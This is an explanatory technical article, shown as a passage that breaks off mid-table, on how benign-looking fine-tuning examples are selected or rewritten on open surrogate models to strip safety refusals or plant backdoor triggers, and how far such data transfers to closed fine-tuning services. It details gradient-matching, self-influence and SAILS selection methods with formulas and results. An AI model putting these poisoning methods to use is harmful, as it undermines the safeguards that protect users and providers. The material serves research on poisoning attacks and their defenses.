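# Transfer of Training-Data Attacks from Open Models to Closed Fine-Tuning Services

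## What is a closed fine-tuning service, and why would an attacker use a surrogate?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a fairly small set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or style. Several companies sell this as a service for closed models, meaning models whose weights they keep private. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The customer uploads examples and can then use the fine-tuned model, but doesn't receive its weights. With open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, anyone can download the weights and do the fine-tuning themselves.

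Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and some of the training examples that do this look harmless. The usual methods for finding them require access to the model's internals, which a closed service does not provide. An attacker can instead use an open-weight model, the surrogate, to find or write such examples, then upload them in the hope that they have the same effect on the closed model, the target.

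### Fine-tuning and refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt and the answer that the model ought to give. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, so an answer the model finds unlikely has a high loss. Training searches for weights that make the total loss small. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, write the same goal as a maximization:

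θ* = arg max Σ log π_θ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the desired answer, θ the weights, and π_θ(y | x) the probability of the answer given the prompt. The sum runs over all the examples.

The training program adjusts the model's weights in small steps. For each batch of examples, it computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The program then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One full pass through the examples is called an epoch.

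Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA can express the correction as the product of two thin grids with, say, 65,536 numbers in total. Closed services tend to use LoRA. For example, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide that covers several OpenAI models, names it as the fine-tuning method.

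Before releasing a chat model, developers give it safety alignment training, which uses examples of good behavior, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. The most visible result is that the model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for malware. But that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and later training can change it.

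An aligned model tends to refuse a harmful prompt, so training it on a harmful example, which supplies a compliant answer, moves it from refusal toward compliance. Wang and colleagues point out that a harmless example can have the same effect. Suppose a model wrongly refuses an innocent question because the wording sounds dangerous, and the training data pairs that question with an ordinary helpful answer. Training again replaces a refusal with compliance. This does no harm if the model learns only to answer that sort of question, but if it learns to refuse less in general, it will also comply with harmful requests that are not in the data.

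### A job on a closed service

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a typical job. The customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, one per line, then creates a job that specifies the base model, the file and the training method. Training takes minutes or hours, and the customer can check its status while it runs. When training ends, the service returns the name of a new model, which the customer can use to prompt it like any other OpenAI model. The service also saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, after each epoch and keeps the last three.

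Customers can control a few training settings. Microsoft's service lets them set the batch size, the number of epochs, the random seed and a multiplier on the learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and an "adapter size", which governs how many parameters the job trains. The multiplier scales a rate that the provider chooses. Customers also see some measurements, mainly the loss on their training and validation examples and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

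The provider keeps the weights hidden both before and after training. Microsoft states that customers who fine-tune models for its serverless deployments have exclusive use of the result but cannot download it. Without the weights, a customer cannot compute gradients or inspect hidden states, the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes text. For a model with seven billion weights, the gradient of a single example has seven billion entries, but the customer sees only one loss figure for a whole batch. The customer also does not know exactly how the developer aligned the model, or every check the provider runs on the data and the finished model.

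OpenAI, whose GPT-3.5 Turbo was the target of the early attacks, is also restricting access to fine-tuning. It stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new organizations in May 2026 and from inactive ones in July, and it will accept none from its remaining customers after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft's guide still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning, and Google's uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example, so whether attacks transfer to closed services will still matter after OpenAI stops accepting jobs.

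### Three kinds of harmful training data

A data-level attack works only through the content or choice of the training examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies data and the victim trains on it using their own procedure. The review distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A closed service lets an attacker influence training only through the data and the few controls just described.

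The crudest version uses openly harmful examples, which pair dangerous requests with compliant answers. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that fine-tuning on ten of them overrode many of a model's guardrails and cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The attacker needs no surrogate to choose these examples, because harmful answers are easy to recognize. But as *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) explains, moderation models easily catch such pairs too, so later attackers looked for data that those models would miss.

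Selected data consists of existing, benign-looking examples that the attacker picks for their effect. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) give the standard demonstration in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They removed explicitly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then scored each remaining entry by how similarly Llama-2-7B-Chat processes it and a handful of harmful examples, and fine-tuned that model on the 100 top scorers. Their main measure was the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants, which here meant giving explicit help with a harmful request. The ASR was 0% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 selected Alpaca examples, it was 71.0% with one scoring method and 66.5% with another. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or math questions,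 which a content reviewer would be unlikely to flag.

An attacker who optimizes data goes further and rewrites the examples to strengthen their effect. Wang and colleagues reworded harmless instructions until the aligned model became more likely to refuse them, but kept the original answers. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues had a language model revise whole examples over many rounds and favored the versions whose gradients were closest to those of harmful examples. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes sampling a stronger subset of benign data from altering the data.

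### Why the attacker needs a surrogate

If an attacker cannot tell from an example's text whether it is dangerous, they have to look in the model, most naturally at the example's gradient. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the gradient as a signal of how an example changes the model rather than what the example looks like. Two texts on unrelated subjects can have similar gradients, in which case training on either will move the weights in much the same direction.

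He and colleagues turn this into a score. After one small training step on an innocent example, the loss on a second example falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). If the second example is a harmful request with a compliant answer, a large dot product means that training on the innocent example makes compliance more likely. Estimates of this kind are called influence scores. He and colleagues' other method compares hidden states, and Wang and colleagues' rewriting method uses the probability the model assigns to a fixed refusal sentence, which their search recomputes as it tries new words. A service that returns only a loss curve and a model name doesn't provide the gradients, hidden states or probabilities these methods need.

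The calculation takes little time on an open-weight model. Reddy and colleagues, who wanted to clean data rather than poison it, computed compressed gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors. An attacker can do the same on a surrogate and upload only the resulting training data.

In principle, an attacker could do without a surrogate by training the target itself on one candidate data set after another and keeping whichever works best. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) calls each complete run of training and testing an oracle query. Trying every candidate is impractical, because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900. The paper's method trains a small model to predict, from the text alone, which sets will work, but it still needs a few hundred oracle queries. The researchers applied it to a model that they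 could fine-tune only through an interface, so a surrogate is not strictly necessary. Using one does, however, avoid hundreds of paid jobs, each of which gives the provider a chance to notice something odd.

All this assumes that a score from one model carries over to another, and some of the most striking results do not test that assumption. Wang and colleagues generated their data separately for each model they attacked, and Li and colleagues took their guiding gradients from the target in their main experiments. In both cases the surrogate and the target were the same model. The results give a fair idea of what an attacker can do with the target's weights, which the user of a closed service does not have.

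### The customer and the outsider

The attacker may be the customer, who controls the whole training file, chooses among the available settings, and can test the finished model and try again if the result is unsatisfactory. Such a customer usually wants a model for their own use that no longer refuses requests.

The attacker may instead be an outsider who slips examples into data that somebody else will upload. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that organizations often gather instruction data from crowd workers and open-source communities and have difficulty vetting it. An outsider is in a much weaker position because other people's examples dilute the malicious ones, and the victim chooses the model and settings, perhaps without announcing either. If the model answered every harmful request, the victim would also discover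 the problem as soon as they tested it. Outsiders therefore tend to aim for a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' test cases, the model refuses any prompt containing a particular phrase but otherwise behaves normally.

A surrogate saves the customer some failed jobs, but the outsider cannot run the victim's job even once, so a surrogate is almost the only way to rehearse the attack. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume a stronger attacker, one who knows the victim's training procedure and can run experiments with it.

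### What counts as transfer

Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate to select 100 examples, trains a closed target on them, and measures an ASR of 60%. Suppose also that 100 examples drawn at random from the same pool give 57% with the same target and settings. (Both figures are invented.) The provider has a serious problem, since nearly any fine-tuning seems to remove the model's refusals. But selecting examples with the surrogate added only three percentage points, so the surrogate was of little use to the attacker.

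Transfer means that data chosen or optimized on the surrogate changes the target more than comparable random data does. The random-data baseline is the result of training the same target on equally many examples drawn at random from the same pool. In He and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, the baseline was 13.0%, and the better of their two methods scored 58 points higher. That gain was measured on the same model used to select the data, so it is a benchmark for selection without transfer. Testing transfer means measuring how much of such a gain remains on a different target.

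The baseline varies a lot between runs. He and colleagues' 13.0% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so a lead of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that an attack is better. Muhamed and colleagues saw backdoor success range from 3% to 80% across three settings, depending only on which examples they poisoned. A mediocre attack could look very effective if it is compared with a single random draw that happened to do badly.

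The scoring method also has to stay the same. The models that scored 71.0% in He and colleagues' experiment were scored by a judge that counted only explicit help. When the researchers instead counted every answer without a refusal phrase, the same models scored 94.6%, and the baseline rose to 18.7%.

The choice of starting pool matters a good deal for optimized data. In the rewriting experiments of Li and colleagues, one set of examples began as openly harmful text and another as benign-looking text that an earlier method had ranked as risky. Either set might easily work better than random everyday instructions in an attack on a new target, even before rewriting. To show that the rewriting helped, one would have to compare the rewritten examples with the originals.

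## How is training data chosen or optimized on a surrogate?

Most selection methods score every example in a pool by how much training on it is predicted to weaken refusals, then keep the highest-scoring ones. The best-known score is the influence score, which can be derived in a short calculation.

### The influence score

Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on an example z, and η for the learning rate. One training step on z moves the weights from θ to

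θ′ = θ − η g(z)

Now take a second example, z′. If the weights move only a little, the loss on z′ changes by about the movement of each weight times the rate at which the loss responds to that weight, added up over all weights. With angle brackets for the dot product:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ⟨g(z′), θ′ − θ⟩

The movement θ′ − θ is −η g(z). Substituting it gives the influence score:

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

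The left side is the drop in the loss on z′. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, the drop is negative, meaning that training on z makes the model worse at z′. He et al. took this estimate from TracIn, a 2020 method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples.

The estimate is only accurate for one small step, on one example, from the starting weights. The fine-tuning runs of He and colleagues took 25 steps on batches of 20 examples, and the gradients change as the weights move. In one test on school math problems, the selected examples did much more damage in batches of 10 or 20 than in batches of 50. The researchers attribute this to small batches being closer to the one-example calculation, but with a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches also mean more training steps.

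### Representation matching and gradient matching

He et al. compared two ways of finding benign examples that act like harmful ones. Both start from an anchor, a small reference set of harmful requests with compliant answers. Their anchor had ten examples, all about illegal activities.

Representation matching takes the model's final hidden state at the last token of each example's answer, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. It then picks the benign examples whose lists have the highest cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both lists to length 1) to those of the anchor. This takes little compute because the model processes each text only once, without computing gradients. But texts with similar hidden states don't necessarily change the model in the same way when it is trained on them.

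Gradient matching uses the influence score, with two adjustments. The raw dot product mostly picked out short texts, so the researchers scaled every gradient to length 1. They also computed the loss on only the first ten tokens of each answer, because those tokens usually determine whether the model refuses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the same idea, that alignment mostly affects the first few output tokens, as one current explanation for why fine-tuning removes alignment so easily.

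Training on benign examples selected from Alpaca did at least as much damage as training on 100 openly harmful examples. The ASR was 71.0% with representation matching and 66.5% with gradient matching, compared with 65.8% for the harmful examples. On Dolly, gradient matching gave 53.3%, representation matching 31.8%, and random examples 8.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, representation matching ranked the examples in the wrong order, since its top 100 gave 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%. Gradient matching got 53.4% from its top 100 and 19.4% from its bottom 100, but random GSM8K problems already gave 41.0%, so selection added little.

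These scores partly detect format. With the illegal-activities anchor, 45 of the 100 Alpaca examples that gradient matching ranked highest were requests for lists. He et al. then picked examples by keyword and got 39.4% from 100 lists and 56.3% from 100 math questions, compared with a random baseline of 13.0%. The keyword search for math therefore recovered about four-fifths of the gain from gradient matching without using a surrogate.

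### Why one anchor was not enough

The simplest form of gradient matching ranks examples only by their similarity to the harmful anchor. It ranked them badly, because the least similar examples, which should have been the safest, did more damage than the most similar ones. On Dolly, the 100 most similar examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, and the 100 least similar gave 47.9%. On Alpaca, the rates were 46.6% and 53.1%.

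He and colleagues therefore added a safe anchor, made of the same ten requests with refusals as answers. They averaged the gradients in each anchor, which gives two reference directions, g_harm and g_safe, and ranked the pool by

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

With this rule, the top 100 Alpaca examples gave 66.5% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%. For Dolly, the figures were 53.3% and 17.5%.

A toy case with only two weights shows what the second anchor changes. Let g_harm = (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe = (0.6, −0.8), and take three candidate examples:

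| Candidate | Gradient | Similarity to g_harm | Similarity to g_safe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.80 | 1.40 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | −0.28 | 1.24 |

Using the harmful anchor alone gives the ranking C, A, B, while using both anchors gives B, C, A. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A lowers the loss on the compliant answer by about 0.08 and the loss on the refusal by 0.06, so both answers become more likely and the balance between them hardly shifts. A step on B lowers the loss on compliance by only 0.06 but raises the loss on refusal by 0.08. An attacker cares about the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Since the loss is a negative log probability, the difference in the last column, multiplied by the learning rate, is the predicted change in the log of that ratio.

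He and colleagues speculate that the single anchor failed because it misses some confounding factor. Judging from the algebra, a likely candidate is the subject or wording of the requests. The two-anchor score equals ⟨g(z), g_harm − g_safe⟩, and both anchors contain the same requests, so the subtraction removes whatever their gradients share because of subject or wording and leaves mostly the difference between complying and refusing.

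The choice of anchor still matters a lot. When the researchers replaced the illegal-activities examples with ten from the hate-speech category, the ASR of the top 100 Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%.

By 2026 this rule had become a baseline for cleaning training data, and Reddy and colleagues compared it with other filters on the Tulu 3 data set. Their own filter compares each example with clusters of 43,469 unsafe responses, using the gradient over the whole text but only from the last four blocks of the network. They tested the filters against a standard jailbreak that appends an optimized string to a harmful request. Removing the top-scoring 20% of the data before training a Qwen model cut the jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to 37%, while a filter that used a language model to judge the content lowered it only to 47.3%. The new filter also beat the two-anchor rule against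 this jailbreak on all three model families in the study.

That is a little surprising, because the new filter has no safe anchor. Perhaps thousands of varied responses average out the quirks that spoiled a ranking based on ten. It may also be easier to remove a risky fifth of a data set than to pick out the worst 100 examples.

Other defenses have returned to hidden states, which take less compute. *DataShield* (2026) describes LARF, which finds the layers most sensitive to alignment and then compares examples at those layers. DataShield's own method, as Reddy and colleagues summarize it, finds a direction in the hidden states that separates compliant answers from refusals, and ranks training texts by how far they shift along that direction.

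### Self-Inf-N, a score without anchors

An attacker may not want to depend on a well-chosen anchor. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, did without one by measuring an example's influence on itself:

Self-Inf(z) = ⟨g(z), g(z)⟩

This is the squared length of the gradient. It is large when the model gives the example a low probability and one training step on it would change the weights a lot. Statisticians use such scores to find outliers, such as mislabeled data. The formula includes no measure of harm. Guan and colleagues reasoned that alignment training keeps a model within a region of safe behavior, so the examples that move it furthest are the most likely to push it out.

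The plain score did find damaging examples, but over 90% of them had extremely short answers. A model trained on one-word answers starts giving one-word answers. It may no longer refuse a harmful request, but a single word is of little use to anyone, and the model gets worse at everything else too. The researchers therefore added a term for the length of the answer, in tokens:

Score(z) = log(Self-Inf(z) + 1) + log(length + 1)

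Suppose one example has a self-influence of 1,000,000 and a one-token answer, and another has a self-influence of 100,000 and a 200-token answer. These values are invented but within the range the researchers observed. The plain score ranks the first example far above the second. The corrected score, using natural logarithms, is 14.5 for the first and 16.8 for the second, so the example with the longer answer ranks higher.

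Guan and colleagues score examples by adding log(Self-Inf + 1) and log(length + 1), which ranks them exactly as the product (Self-Inf + 1) × (length + 1) would. They say they took logarithms because self-influence runs into the hundreds of thousands and length only to about a thousand, so self-influence would dominate if they simply added or multiplied the two. That is right for addition, but multiplying would have worked just as well.

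They tested the corrected score, Self-Inf-N, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, again with 100 examples. They measured the harmfulness score, a judge model's average rating of answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). On Dolly, Self-Inf-N reached 3.71, the two-anchor rule 3.40 and random selection 1.21. On Alpaca the figures were 3.47, 3.52 and 1.13. The two methods are about equally strong, but Self-Inf-N is more practical because it needs no anchors. The length correction also preserved more of the model's general ability. On MT-Bench, which tests this, models trained on the corrected selection scored 3.48 (Dolly) and 3.85 (Alpaca), against about 1.6 with the plain score. The original model scored 5.40, so the damage to its usefulness was still considerable.

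The effects of the two selections differed more after further training. Guan and colleagues trained models on each selection, then on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Across three learning rates, the Self-Inf-N models kept harmfulness scores between 2.78 and 3.39, while the two-anchor models fell to between 1.62 and 2.13. A model trained on the clinical data alone scored 1.31.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the choice of examples matters this much. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they trained aligned models on 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, on 100 that conflicted least, and on 100 drawn at random. All three sets damaged refusals to a comparable degree, and the attack success rate reached 85.7% across all their experiments. They conclude that conflicting outliers are enough to break safety but are not necessary.

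The low random baselines in the two earlier studies, both on Llama-2-7B-Chat, seem to contradict this. The difference in models may explain the discrepancy. Guo and colleagues did their detailed analysis on a checkpoint aligned with the Align-10k data set. That checkpoint may have resisted fine-tuning less than Meta's chat model does, which would leave careful selection little to add.

### Choosing a whole set

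All of these scores apply to one example at a time, which makes sense only if the effect of a set is roughly the sum of the effects of its members. Muhamed and colleagues tested that assumption with backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. In their three settings, the attacker wants a trigger phrase to make the model refuse a harmless request ("refusal"), output a destructive system command ("command") or agree to a harmful request ("compliance"). Within each setting, the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples stay fixed, and the attacker chooses only which examples to poison from a pool of 800 or 900.

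Let R(S) be the result of training on a poison set S, and let zᵢ be 1 if example i is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Then

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The constant c is the starting level, aᵢ is the separate effect of example i, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together. bᵢⱼ is negative when the two examples teach the same thing and positive when each makes the other more effective. A method that ranks single examples can estimate their separate effects badly, which Muhamed and colleagues call precision loss. Even with perfect estimates, it can pick a poor set because it ignores the interactions, which they call additivity loss.

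They found plenty of both. To measure interactions in the refusal setting, they built a set one example at a time, testing every possible addition and keeping the best. The attack success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three, and 76% with four. The four examples that were strongest individually gave only 49% together, and four copies of the single strongest gave 0%.

They tested the precision of TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients and corrects for the curvature of the loss, by comparing its ranking of single examples with the measured effect of training on each one. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) was 0.52 in the refusal setting, 0.23 in the command setting and −0.17 in the compliance setting. The example TRAK ranked highest was never the one that worked best.

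Their own method, SAILS, learns to rate whole sets. The attacker first draws a few hundred random sets and uses one oracle query (a full training run and test) on each. A small language model, DistilBERT, then learns to predict a run's result from the text of all the examples in the set. This scorer can rate 500,000 new sets in about five minutes. SAILS runs the full training and test on each of a shortlist of about ten sets, mostly top-rated ones plus a few chosen at random. It adds the results to the scorer's training data and repeats the process. At the end, it returns the set with the best measured result.

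The scorer predicts the model's loss on the backdoor behavior instead of the attack success rate (ASR). In the refusal setting, 82% of random sets have an ASR of exactly zero, so ASR can't be used to tell which of those sets nearly worked.

The attacker makes the final choice using real runs, so the scorer only has to get one strong set onto the shortlist. Muhamed and colleagues prove that if the attacker tests only the top-rated sets, the best tested set falls short of the best proposed set by at most the scorer's underestimate of the best proposed set plus its smallest overestimate of any shortlisted set. For example, the best proposed set might miss the shortlist because the scorer predicts 70% when it would really reach 80%. If a shortlisted set is predicted to reach 75% and really reaches 72%, the bound is 10 + 3 = 13 points, and the actual loss is at most 8.

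The table gives the ASR for the smaller version of the three settings, measured on test prompts not used in the selection. "Runs" is the number of oracle queries. The method in the second row combines TRAK with a measure of hidden-state similarity.

| Method | Runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10 | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| TRAK with hidden states | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
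| Random sets, average | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Random sets, best found | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The main claim is that SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 30 points on average, but that compares 1,500 runs with ten. With equal numbers of runs, the lead is still large, at 21 points. The table also shows that the influence scores contributed little at 1,500 runs, since picking the best of 1,500 random sets did just as well on average.

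The 1,500 runs for one setting took about 76 hours on a single high-end processor, or roughly $75 to $150 at cloud prices. An attacker can also train the scorer on short, cheap runs and use it to pick sets for longer runs with more clean data. In that test, SAILS reached 80%, 69% and 58% in the three settings, compared with 48%, 43% and 56% for the best TRAK variant, so its advantage almost disappeared in the third setting, compliance.

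These results come from a training procedure that processes all the data at once, which makes each run repeatable. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the same poison sets, the attacks failed completely under that procedure. With ordinary small batches, some runs on the same data still reached success rates as high as 71%. Whether a poison set works can therefore depend on training details that an outside attacker does not control.

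### When a higher score means a weaker attack

A larger pool can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the selection method. Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool for SmolLM-360M, a small open model, from 900 examples to 50,000. TRAK found sets with higher scores, but the ASR fell from 36% to 16%, even though the larger pool contained everything in the smaller one. With SAILS, the ASR rose from 60% to 68%.

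An example's score is its true effect plus an error, so searching for the highest score selects for large errors as well as large effects. A bigger pool contains more examples whose scores are far too high. If these displace the truly strong examples at the top of the ranking, more searching makes the attack worse. Researchers call this a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

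Plain TRAK failed partly because it chose redundant examples. In the full-size refusal setting, it stayed between 3% and 6% at every pool size. Penalizing examples that resembled those already in the set raised this to 76% with the best combination of penalty and pool size, close to the 80% of SAILS. The penalty helped less in the command setting, where TRAK reached 49%, compared with 69% for SAILS. The attacker would also have to find the right penalty, which varied with pool size.

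An attacker can also optimize training data by rewriting it. They change some of the words in an example, recompute the score on the surrogate, keep the change if the score went up, and repeat. The changes may be random substitutions or paraphrases from a language model, and the score may be any of those above. Rewriting can produce examples that no existing pool contains, but every accepted change is another chance to exploit an error in the score. Muhamed and colleagues tried it with TRAK, editing one example in each poison set, and the score roughly doubled in all three settings. The ASR rose from 38% to 69% in the refusal setting but stayed between 9% and 13% in the other two. The optimized text also often degenerated into strings of unrelated words, which would no longer look harmless.

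A learned scorer has the same weakness. In another SmolLM experiment, Muhamed and colleagues trained a language model to write poison examples and rewarded it based on the scorer's predictions. With a fixed scorer, the ASR leveled off at 28%. When they kept retraining the scorer on new measurements, the ASR reached 56%, still short of the 68% that SAILS got by searching an existing pool. Rewarding the model based on real results gave 74%, but took about 6,500 runs.

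Regular measurement catches errors in the search, but an attacker who works on a surrogate measures only a training set's effect on the surrogate. Testing a shortlist there removes sets whose scores overestimate that effect. To rule out sets that work only on the surrogate, the attacker would have to train the target.

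## Does data chosen on one open model work on another?

With open-weight models, researchers can choose data on one model, train a second model on it, and compare the result with that of training on random data. Several groups have done the first two steps, but fewer have made the comparison. Without it, an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning can look like transfer.

### Selected examples on three other models

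The cleanest test comes from He and colleagues. Each of their methods picked 100 Alpaca examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then fine-tuned the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the newer Llama-3-8B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct on each set, and separately on random Alpaca examples.

One way to summarize the outcome is the share of the surrogate's gain that the target retains:

retained share = (selected − random, on the target) ÷ (selected − random, on the surrogate)

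With representation matching, the gain was 71.0 − 13.0 = 58.0 points on the surrogate and 71.8 − 28.8 = 43.0 points on Llama-2-13B, so Llama-2-13B retained 43.0 ÷ 58.0, or 74%, of the surrogate's gain. The table gives the ASR values in percent, with standard deviations over five runs, and the retained shares calculated from the ASR values.

| Model trained | Representation matching | Gradient matching | Random | Retained (representation) | Retained (gradient) |
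|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (surrogate) | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 13.0 ± 8.6 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.8 ± 3.6 | 61.8 ± 4.0 | 28.8 ± 8.5 | 74% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0 ± 9.5 | 43.3 ± 11.3 | 25.9 ± 3.4 | 54% | 33% |
| Gemma-7B | 49.3 ± 5.1 | 48.8 ± 7.5 | 34.2 ± 8.0 | 26% | 27% |

Selected data beat random data on every target, so the selection transferred to some extent. Raw ASR overstates this transfer. Representation matching scored slightly higher on Llama-2-13B than on the surrogate, but random examples also did more than twice as much damage there.

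Judging from the standard deviations, each share has a standard error of about 7 to 10 percentage points. That is small enough to separate 74% from 26%, but too large to separate 33% from 27%. The standard deviations for the selected sets also omit variation from the choice of data, because each is a single set trained five times, while the random baseline averages five different draws. A different anchor might have produced a set that transfers better or worse.

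A high random baseline leaves less room for a gain, which could make a target look resistant to transfer. Dividing each gain by the difference between the baseline and 100% corrects for this. The shares for representation matching then rise to 91%, 63% and 34%, in the same order as before.

The Gemma result has two further problems. He et al. trained Gemma at less than half the learning rate of the other models, which may have weakened the effect of the selected data. They also didn't use Gemma itself to select examples. Perhaps no choice of 100 Alpaca examples would do much better than random on that model. If so, the low share would mean that Gemma is insensitive to selection, and Llama-2 might still be a good surrogate for it.

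The results for Dolly were different. On Llama-2-13B, random Dolly examples gave 19.7%, representation matching 63.1% and gradient matching 64.3%. The two methods therefore gained 43.4 and 44.6 points over random selection, compared with 23.6 and 45.1 on the surrogate. Gradient matching retained 99% of its gain, and representation matching 184%. A share above 100% means that the selected set produced a larger gain on the larger model than on the surrogate. Within the Llama-2 family, the retained share ranges from 62% to well over 100%, depending on the data and the method.

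It is also unclear how much of this needed a surrogate, since the scores partly detect format. When He and colleagues reformatted the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which requires no surrogate, the ASR on Llama-2-7B rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They did not test whether reformatted or keyword-picked examples do as much damage to Llama-3 and Gemma as the selected ones. If such examples do, the surrogate contributed nothing to the attack on those models.

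### High self-influence examples

Guan and colleagues selected 100 examples with Self-Inf-N on Llama-2-7B-Chat and used them to fine-tune Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B. They report that the fine-tuned models were much less safe than the originals, and describe the transfer as strong.

But the original model is the wrong comparison, since random Alpaca examples alone gave Gemma-7B an ASR of 34.2% in the experiment above.

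Guan and colleagues do give a random baseline in a separate test on Qwen2-7B. The harmfulness score was 1.63 with random examples and 3.22 with Self-Inf-N. They don't say which model selected the examples. If it was Llama-2, Qwen2 retained about two-thirds of the gain, which would be the best cross-family result for benign data. If Qwen2 selected its own examples, the test doesn't measure transfer.

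Li and colleagues later used the same selection methods as baselines for their own attack and got much weaker results on the newer models. The table shows harmfulness scores after training on 100 examples alone.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.69 |
| Self-Inf-N | 3.46 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Two-anchor rule | 3.08 | 2.52 | 2.57 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.46 | 4.65 | 4.54 |

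If the selected sets all came from Llama-2, this would be a striking failure of transfer. Li and colleagues don't say which model the sets were selected on, but Llama-2 and Llama-3 almost certainly received the same sets, most likely selected on Llama-2. They mixed each set with ordinary data, ran it through a text-quality filter at five levels of strictness, and recorded how many examples survived. Survival depends on the texts, not on the model trained afterwards, and for both selection methods the survival rates listed under Llama-2 and Llama-3 are identical at all five levels.

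Qwen2 seems to have received a different Self-Inf-N set, since only 12% of it survived the strictest filter, compared with 39% for the other two models. It was presumably selected on Qwen2 itself, yet it barely raised the score. (For the two-anchor rule, Qwen2's rates differ from the others at one level only, so the origin of that set is anyone's guess.)

Failed transfer therefore can't explain all of the weak results, and training settings may explain more of them. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Qwen2 at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Llama-2, and at a quarter of the rate Guan and colleagues used for Qwen2. Openly harmful examples worked just as well at the low rate, but benign-looking ones may need a higher one. If so, their apparent transfer depends heavily on a setting that differs from paper to paper.

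### Rewritten examples and their seeds

In their main attack, Li and colleagues use gradients to guide rewriting and also aim for texts that the quality filter rates highly. To test transfer, they rewrote harmful seeds using Llama-2-7B-Chat, kept the best 100, and trained other models on them, both alone and mixed with 1,900 ordinary Dolly examples. The table also includes their results for clean Dolly data, where available.

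| Model trained | Untouched | Clean Dolly | Rewritten plus Dolly | Rewritten alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (surrogate) | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.55 | 3.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.28 | 2.74 | 3.97 | 4.09 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.69 | 2.20 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.10 | – | 3.37 | 3.58 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.11 | – | 2.08 | 3.77 |

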